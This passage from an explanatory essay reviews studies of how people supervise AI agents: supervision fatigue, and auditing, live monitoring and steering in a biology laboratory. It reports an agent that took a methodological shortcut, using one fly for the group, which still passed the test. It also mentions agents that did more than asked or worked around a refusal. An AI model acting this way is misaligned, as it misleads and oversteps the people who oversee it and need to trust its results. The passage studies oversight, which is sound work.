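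Supervising agents was also tiring. Although 83% of respondents said agents reduced their workload, 63% found at least half of the survey's ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Tracking changes across files, sessions or agents was among the most demanding. Half of the respondents sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. A developer under that pressure is unlikely to investigate whether a small oddity means the agent has changed.

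### Auditing, live monitoring and steering in a laboratory

Scientific work is often harder to check than code, because a correct-looking number can come from an invalid method. *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh's July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where a team was testing how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex did ordinary research tasks. Passi and Singh distinguish auditing (checking an agent's work afterwards), live monitoring (following it while it runs) and steering (setting its instructions and limits beforehand).

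One case shows why auditing has to cover an agent's method as well as its answer. The agent was asked to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted range and passed the test. The lead researcher found the error only by reviewing how the agent had worked, and called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

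If an update had introduced that shortcut, a comparison of scores before and after would have shown no difference. A developer who reruns old jobs and checks only whether the results match could miss such a change too. But reviewing how an agent reached its results takes time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling more than 7,000 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

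For live monitoring, the team recommends showing people a few informative cues instead of everything the agent does. The lead researcher used a plot of a fly's left and right front legs. When a fly walks, the two lines should rise and fall in turn, so if they don't, there is an error in the analysis. But the plot can miss some errors. For example, some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that overlooks this can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the plot still looks normal. The example suggests what a good cue might look like, but the team did not watch its agents live, so it is unknown whether a busy person would notice the cue in time.

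Supervisors steering an agent had to decide how much to write down. A short instruction let them see what the agent assumed, because it had to choose its own method, but they learned less from its success with a long instruction that supplied much of the method. In a small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the short instruction, but the long one cost more to run.

Detailed instructions also help when an agent changes, because they make its behaviour depend less on its defaults. If the developer had written "always run the full test suite", the update might have made no difference. But she had no reason to write that while the agent was already doing so, and an instruction that corrects a fault in one version may be useless or harmful with the next. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 50.5% of people set limits on an agent in advance, 69.2% interrupted or redirected it while it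 worked, and 52.3% checked the result at the end.

Passi and Singh argue that vendors and employers often hold users responsible for oversight without giving them the knowledge, visibility or time it requires. Their cases support this, but the cases all come from one team of specialists whose job was to find an agent's mistakes. Ordinary users have less expertise and time, so they would probably miss more mistakes.

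### Almost nothing about updates

None of these three studies reports how people find out that an agent has been updated, or what they do about it. Salerno and colleagues come closest. Two of their interviewees became more willing to grant permissions as they gained experience with particular agents or models, and another came to trust the tools more as they matured. The study doesn't say whether these people could connect the improvement they noticed to a specific release. The researchers also asked about unexpected behaviour, and the examples they report are of agents that did more than asked or worked around a refusal.

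The survey by Wu and colleagues had no question about updates, but 37% of developers said they often restarted sessions that had become too long or confused. Many people therefore seem to recognise behavioural drift within a session and have a remedy for it. Most developers also switched models themselves, with 73% choosing a model to suit the difficulty of the task and 41% using different models for different stages of the work. A developer who switches models needs a separate mental model of each one and must remember which she is using.

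The laboratory team had the most suitable method because it designed tasks it could rerun on new versions of an agent to track what changed. Passi and Singh don't report what the scientists found in those comparisons, or whether they had expected the differences.

This silence doesn't show that users fail to notice updates, because the researchers were mainly asking about other things. The complaints that led Anthropic to find its faults in spring 2026 show that some users do notice. A user may also experience a change without recognising it. If an agent starts making careless edits, the user may blame their own instructions, an unusually hard job or bad luck, and an interviewer who asks about permissions won't hear about it.

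The sample may also be missing the people most affected, because Wu and colleagues surveyed only current users and so excluded anyone who gave up on agents after a bad update. If those who left were better at spotting the decline, the remaining users will seem less observant than supervisors in general. But the remaining users may be the better judges if the others left because of one unlucky failure.

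A vendor could fill much of this gap during a gradual release by asking a random sample of customers on each version what they expect the agent to do on the job they have just given it, then comparing their answers with the log.
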